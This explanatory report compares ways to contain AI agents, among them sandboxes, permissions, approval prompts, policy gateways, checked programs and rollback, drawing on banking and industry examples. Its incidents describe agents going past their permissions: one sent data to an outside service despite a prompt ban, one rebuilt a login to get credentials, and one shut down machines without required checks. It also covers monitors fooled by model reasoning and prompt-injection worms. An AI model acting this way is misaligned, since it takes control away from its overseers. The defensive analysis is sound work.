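The evidence on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI's reasoning monitor would have caught its agents early. But when Anthropic tested a new monitor of this kind on its own incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A bank would benefit from including at least one monitor that checks only network traffic, as AISI's did, because the model's written reasoning cannot affect that monitor's alerts.

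### Is sandboxing sufficient?

Green asked this question in a September 30 post in which he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. Each side can find some support in the 2026 incidents.

In defense of sandboxing, no agent in these accounts escaped a sandbox that was actually sealed. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. AISI says good containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries, which is an argument for stronger boundaries.

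A sealed sandbox is seldom useful. OpenAI's agents needed packages, AISI's needed tools, and Claude Cowork can't work without contacting Anthropic's servers. Each connection that makes an agent useful adds software that may have flaws, and OpenAI's agents found several flaws in one product within weeks. Anthropic regards secure infrastructure as one of several necessary layers of protection, and wants Claude to behave well when the others fail.

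Green's own argument is about what passes between sandboxes. OpenAI's agents were isolated from each other during training runs, but they left instructions in a shared package server that changed what other agents did. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green imagines the same thing happening between personal assistants through email or shared documents. He writes that this combination has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs", where a worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. He also cites OpenAI's evidence that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, though he notes that nobody has seen one in the wild.

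If Green is right, strengthening each sandbox does little to reduce this risk, because the harmful text travels through a channel that the agents are supposed to use. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a related gap in permissions. The permissions of a gym's agent specified which booking function it could call, but not whose reservation it could change.

Much of the disagreement over whether sandboxing is enough depends on what the sandbox is meant to prevent. A sandbox with no route to the rule store and no credential for it is strong protection against direct changes, provided the bank has also closed the indirect paths. None of the 2026 incidents contradicts this, since the agents always had a route. Sandboxing alone clearly cannot stop an agent from influencing anyone outside the sandbox, because the bank wants the tool's drafts to influence the approver.

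Green's argument matters most when a bank runs several agents. If the agent that reads customers' letters and the one that drafts rules keep notes in a shared folder, hidden instructions in a letter could affect what the approver sees without any program leaving its sandbox. Separate folders would close that path, and an agent that only reads last month's transfers doesn't need another agent's notes on a letter.

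## How does isolation compare with other ways of restricting software tools?

A bank can restrict an AI tool without isolating it. It can give the model written instructions, narrow the permissions of the tool's account, or ask a person before each action. It can also check each request at a gateway, check each program before it runs, or make changes easy to undo. Most real systems combine several of these methods. They can be compared by what happens under each when the bank's agent tries to raise the transfer limit from 10,000 to a million.

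### Written instructions

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "Do not change the live rules." It can cover situations that would be hard to describe in code, and it can have a large effect. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios that measured how often coding agents did more than the user had asked. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the task covered, Claude Code's rate of extra actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

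But an instruction doesn't remove permissions, as SaaStr and PocketOS found, so an agent with a write credential could still change the limit. Microsoft had this problem with Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. It could do this despite a prohibition in its prompt because the network allowed the connection. In another case, the agent found a customer's password and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. The note didn't protect the password, which was now stored in two more places.

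Even a low failure rate matters when an agent works all day. If an instruction fails once in 1,000 opportunities and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 opportunities is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker can also keep trying. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a prompt injection benchmark, but the success rate rose to 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results.

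### Least privilege and roles

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Organisations usually apply it through roles, which are named sets of permissions. The bank could give the tool's account a "rule drafter" role that can read past transfers and write to the draft branch. The tool would then have its own credential, but the rule store would reject that credential if the tool tried to change the limit.

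This protection fails if the tool can get a better credential, as two agents did. The agent at PocketOS found one in a file. Microsoft's agent, after its token for the code-sharing site GitHub expired, read the source code of its own runtime, reconstructed the login procedure, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. Microsoft has since moved the runtime out of the agent's reach. Like Tracekit Box, Microsoft now gives programs in the sandbox only a placeholder for the credential, but each of Microsoft's placeholders works only once, for one operation at one destination, during the tool call that requested it.

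Roles designed for people are often too broad for a tool. A fraud analyst at the bank may need to release held transfers, so an agent that uses the analyst's role to read those transfers can also release them. Permissions can also outlast the task they were granted for. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that issues a temporary token for each subtask and withdraws it when the subtask ends.

A shared agent adds the risk of a "confused deputy", a program with broad permissions that someone with fewer permissions can use to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to change rules could ask an agent that has permission to change them. Microsoft therefore decides which tools, memory and credentials the agent can use based on who is asking. The agent can never extend that person's authority, though the environment can restrict it further.

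### Approval prompts

With approval prompts, the agent runtime pauses before an action, shows it to a person, and continues if the person agrees. On a programmer's machine, the command then usually runs with that person's credentials. At the bank, the prompt might show the database command that would set the limit to a million, and anyone who read it carefully would refuse.

People asked to approve a tool's actions may not read each request properly. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But a long run of harmless requests makes people more likely to miss a harmful one.

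After Anthropic let Claude Code edit project files freely inside a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. Users may review the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they do.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Automatic approval can work for a programmer who is watching the agent and understands its commands. Anthropic's "auto mode" also automates some of the safer approvals. It stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted, so roughly one in six gets through.

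An approval prompt usually covers a single command, while the reviewer of a rule change sees the whole edit with its test results. A user who approves 20 commands one at a time may never see their combined effect.

### A refund under 500

A policy gateway is a program that sits between an agent and the systems it uses. It checks each request against a written policy, then forwards or refuses it. If the gateway is set up well, the model never holds the credential for the system behind it.

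Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, made the case for gateways in January 2026. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, accepts that careful prompting helps agents succeed, but considers it insufficient for safety. His sample policy lets a customer service agent issue refunds:

allow if user = refund-agent and action = refund and amount < 500

Elsewhere in the post he mentions a different policy, in which a refund can't exceed the purchase price and each order can have only one. The two policies give quite different answers:

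| Request | Amount under 500 | Up to the price, once per order |
|---|---|---|
| 300 for an item that cost 300 | allowed | allowed |
| 499 for an item that cost 20 | allowed | refused |
| A second refund of 300 on the same order | allowed | refused |
| 600 for an item that cost 600 | refused | allowed |
| 300 for an item the customer is happy with | allowed | allowed |

An isolated tool could only draft these refunds for somebody else to approve. The gateway therefore has an advantage in the first row, where an honest customer gets the money in seconds. But the company accepts the mistakes that the policy allows. The sample policy limits each refund but not the total, so 1,000 refunds of 499 in one night would cost 499,000. It would also accept a negative amount, which the refund program would have to reject.

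Suppose the bank put such a gateway in front of its rule store and let the agent change the transfer limit by at most 10% per request. The gateway would block a single jump from 10,000 to a million, but it would allow 49 successive increases of 10%, which would take the limit to about 1,067,000. Adding the fixed range of 5,000 to 20,000 from the Clark and Wilson example would prevent this.

Gateways depend on isolation. Brooker's agent can't bypass the gateway because network controls stop it from sending data anywhere else. Microsoft found that when one tool in its own system blocked an action, the agent could still carry it out through another channel.

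The policy also has to be right. Amazon's product can translate a policy from ordinary language into its formal policy language, which is convenient but can introduce errors. Rashidi found that all the enforcement mechanisms in his review rely on an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in the policy. Policies that list forbidden commands seem especially weak. In one study he cites, researchers tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. There are usually many ways to write the same command, so a short list of permitted actions is safer.

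### Programs checked before they run

Some agents write a short program for each step instead of making one request at a time. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole program before running any of it. The model writes the code in Scala, and the Scala compiler accepts or rejects it. If the compiler rejects the code, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

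In one example, an account balance is 100, and the model has to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a number. Its program does the subtraction but returns text. The compiler rejects the whole program before it runs, so the balance stays at 100. A system that detected the error only while running the program would already have changed the balance.

The compiler can also restrict a program's access by requiring capabilities, which are values that the program must hold to perform an operation such as opening a file. The surrounding program supplies them. At the bank, it could supply one for reading past transfers and one for saving drafts, but none for writing to the rule store. Code to change the live limit would therefore fail to compile. The surrounding program would keep any real credentials.

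Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA with 949 prompt injection attempts on each of two models. Seven attempts succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini, none of them in the banking tasks. Two earlier systems each allowed none with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. LACUNA doesn't prevent an attacker from misusing a capability that the task needs.

The check also made agents less useful. On 392 customer service tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as "on par", which understates the gap of 14 percentage points. A weaker model solved 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls. In one group of tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of that model's programs. The researchers expect better results from models trained to write this kind of code.

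A program can pass the check and still do the wrong thing. The compiler would accept a limit of either 9,000 or 90,000, because both are whole numbers. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding conditions in future, such as a permitted range. Generated code can also escape the check by starting an outside program or by looking up parts of the system by name while running. A "safe mode" in Scala blocks both. The protection then depends on the compiler and this setting working correctly, and a sandbox around the whole program would help if either failed.

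### Reversible transactions

A system can make a bad change easy to undo instead of preventing it. It saves the state before the agent acts, then either keeps the result or restores the saved state. Rashidi describes two examples. DeltaBox saves only what changed between two states and can restore the earlier one in a few milliseconds. Another sandbox groups an agent's actions into units and can reverse each unit as a whole. Its developers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded.

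The agent can have full write access to a temporary copy of the production rules, much like a draft branch, while the transaction system holds the credential for the original. If the agent raises the limit to a million in the copy, it does no harm as long as the bank discards the copy before anyone uses it.

Undoing a change that has already taken effect is much less reliable. Suppose the agent raises the live limit at 2 a.m. and staff notice at 9 a.m. In the bank's earlier test, the rule held 4,000 transfers a month, or about 39 in seven hours if they arrive evenly, and about two of those would be fraud. Staff can restore the limit in milliseconds, but the money from the fraudulent transfers has already gone. Undoing the change also requires the bank to notice the error and to keep a backup where the agent can't delete it, unlike the backups at PocketOS.

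### The methods side by side

| Method | Who holds the write credential | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | often the tool | misunderstandings about the task | anything the model does regardless |
| Least privilege | the tool has a narrow credential | actions outside its role | stolen credentials, misuse of the role |
| Approval prompts | usually the user | actions that a person recognises as harmful | harm that a tired or hurried person approves |
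| Policy gateway | the gateway or the system behind it | requests that break the policy | harmful requests that fit the policy |
| Checked programs (LACUNA) | the surrounding program | code that lacks a capability or has the wrong form | correct code with a wrong purpose |
| Reversible transactions | the transaction system | lasting damage to stored data | payments, leaks and unnoticed errors |
| Isolation from the rule store | a separate installer | direct changes by the tool | bad drafts that people approve, and indirect paths |

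The bank can use nearly all of these at once. For the rule store, isolation is the best starting point, because a rule-drafting tool doesn't need to write there. An agent that issues refunds has to trigger real payments, so it needs a gateway.

### Who controls a broker's limits

Stockbrokers had to restrict fast automated systems long before there were AI agents. In the US, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity without checking them, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculates that a faulty algorithm placing 1,000 orders a second, for an average of 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

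The SEC, the US securities regulator, responded with *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Brokers' controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

A customer may add stricter limits but can't loosen the broker's, so

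effective limit = min(broker's limit, customer's limit)

The broker also can't rely on risk software that the customer designed, built or maintains, because the SEC did not want customers to "police themselves". An independent company may build and maintain the software, as long as only the broker can decide to adjust the controls. The rule has one narrow exception, for customers that are themselves registered brokers and know the end client better. They can take over some regulatory checks by written contract, but the first broker keeps control of the credit limits and remains responsible for the whole system.

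Under this rule, the customer's algorithm can trade without anyone's approval, as long as it stays within limits it can't change. This combines a gateway for actions with isolation for the rules behind the gateway. The bank could treat a payment agent the same way. The ban on customers' own software is another reason to keep the acceptance tests out of a rule-drafting tool's reach.

The bank should be more careful about copying the permission to tighten limits. If an AI tool could lower the transfer limit without approval, it could set the limit to zero and hold every payment to a new account, which would make thousands of customers wait even though no thief would gain.

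Exclusive control is also hard to maintain. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, faults some firms for letting a trading venue set their financial limits without the firms' involvement.

### Separate safety systems in factories

Factories have long separated the system that runs a process from the one that stops it in an emergency. In a chemical reactor that should run at 150 degrees, for example, a control system continuously adjusts the heating, and a separate safety system turns off the heat if the temperature reaches 180. An AI tool optimizing production might change the 150-degree target, but it should have no way to change the 180-degree shutoff limit.

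The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for safety standards, explains that plants normally keep the two systems apart to reduce failures with a common cause. It wrote its guidance for plants that buy products combining both, because closer integration can weaken the separation that the standard IEC 61511 requires.

A little arithmetic shows why common causes matter so much. Suppose each system fails to prevent an accident once in 100 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. Now suppose that one time in 1,000 a shared fault, such as a bad software update, disables both. The chance that both fail is then about

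0.001 + 0.01² = 0.0011

That is about 11 times higher than before, although each system alone is nearly as reliable as it was. At the bank, two checks on the transfer limit protect less than they seem to if both read the limit from the same database.

Separate computers can still share causes of failure. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also recommends different kinds of technology, independent utilities, and independent maintenance and testing. One of its examples is a relief valve, which can release pressure without software. The bank's nearest equivalent might be a fixed ceiling in the payment network, maintained by a different team. If somebody raised the transfer limit to a million, this ceiling would still stop the largest payments.

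Regulators have started to apply these ideas to AI. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The risks of adding AI listed in the guidance include models of a process that drift over time and ways around safety processes. For example, a worn pump might change how quickly the reactor heats up. A model based on last year's data might then recommend an unsafe setting, which the separate limit of 180 would have to block.

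A factory can often make a reactor safe by stopping everything. Banks have no such safe state, because stopping all payments protects a bank from fraud but causes other serious harm.

### What isolation costs

A sandbox adds little technical overhead for most banks. Its larger drawback is delay. If thieves steal 9,500 five times a day and the bank takes three days to test, approve and install a lower limit, they take 142,500 in that time. A tool with write access might have changed the limit within minutes. The bank can reduce these thefts by approving an emergency limit in advance, which staff on duty can switch to as soon as they see a new pattern.

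Stale snapshots add to the delay. Daily copies are better than weekly ones for detecting new kinds of theft, but somebody has to maintain the export and check that it still masks personal details.

Isolation also limits what tools can do. Anthropic says the limits on its chat service's containers keep the possible damage small but rule out a lot of useful work. If an agent lacks something it needs, it may try another way to finish the task, as Microsoft's agent did with the screenshot. Giving an agent an approved image reader is sometimes better for security than adding another restriction.

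These costs create pressure for exceptions. An analyst asks for a live database connection during an investigation, or a developer wants access to one more website. Each request may be reasonable, and the person who refuses it has to explain the delay, while nobody sees the incident that the refusal prevented. But the risks add up. If the bank grants ten exceptions and each has an independent 2% chance per year of opening a path to the rule store, the chance that at least one does so is

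1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The SEC faced similar pressure. One commenter warned that requiring risk software independent of the customer "could destroy the business model" of some trading arrangements because of the delays it would cause, but the SEC kept the requirement. It also required brokers to review their controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify them. A bank could do the same with its exceptions and give each one an owner and an expiry date. The expiry date is probably more useful than the signature, because an exception then ends unless someone makes a case for keeping it.

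### Microsoft's case that restriction is half the answer

After a year of running Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft concluded that "restriction is only half the answer". If an agent has to ask before every useful action, people are still operating the system one click at a time. The company wants to make many more actions safe enough for the agent to take alone.

One of its incidents shows why a simple list of permitted commands wouldn't be enough. The agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent's memory contained an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, so it ran the shutdown command, which it was permitted to use, without the evidence it needed.

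Microsoft is building a separate guard that checks the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The guard might let an unresponsive test machine restart automatically but require a person's approval to restart an important production server. This approach suits maintenance, which involves many small decisions and where a delay can prolong an outage.

The argument is weaker for production rules, which change rarely and can each affect thousands of decisions. The guard is also the least finished part of Microsoft's design. In production, the agent can read freely, but every change still needs human approval and deletions are blocked. Much of what Microsoft calls the other half is also isolation, including a microVM for each agent, no outgoing connections by default, and credentials that never enter the sandbox. The practical disagreement is fairly small, since Microsoft would tightly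 restrict the agent's environment so that it can work freely inside, and a rule-drafting sandbox should work the same way.

### Yegge's case for fences

In *Fences, not Sandboxes*, Steve Yegge (2026) predicts that AI agents will be governed by laws rather than contained by programs. Yegge, a software engineer, runs 50 to 60 agents to develop and operate his online game, Wyvern. He writes that the game used to go down for days, and that in ten weeks the agents rebuilt its infrastructure and added monitoring.

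He accepts that control suits the models most people use today. He compares Claude Opus's judgment to a fourth-grader's and that of Claude Fable, his preferred model, to a sixth-grader's. But he expects models of Fable's level to become cheap soon. Companies that still give agents narrow tasks and restrict what they can see would then waste most of the agents' ability.

In *Build fences not sandboxes, earn the currency of trust*, a podcast episode about the essay, co-host Andrew Zigler describes the fences as text that appears in an agent's context when it starts down a certain path. The text might be an instruction to check with whoever is responsible. Yegge's agents have built a system of government around these fences, with courts and case law. Zigler uses similar reminders and likes them. He has noticed that his sandboxed agents sometimes try random things when they hit a problem, and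 that a reminder can steer them elsewhere. But he doubts that agents with a sixth-grader's judgment should design their own government.

When the bank's agent tries to write to the rules, the sandbox could return the error "Submit a draft to change this rule" instead of just "Read-only file system". The agent would then be less likely to waste time looking for a way around the restriction, which would still hold if it tried.

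Fences used in place of isolation, though, have the same weakness as any written instruction, as Yegge's own experience shows. He reports finding at least one terrible decision every morning after leaving the agents to work overnight, and one of them recently published an unplanned release of his software tool Beads that "broke everyone". He may accept such mistakes in exchange for fast progress on a game, but a bank that lost money to thieves because of an agent's mistake would have to explain it to its customers and its regulator.

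Yegge would probably answer that models will soon have better judgment, and he may be right. But banks don't let even their most experienced fraud specialists change a payment limit alone. They require separation of duty because people with excellent judgment still make mistakes, and some turn out to be dishonest.
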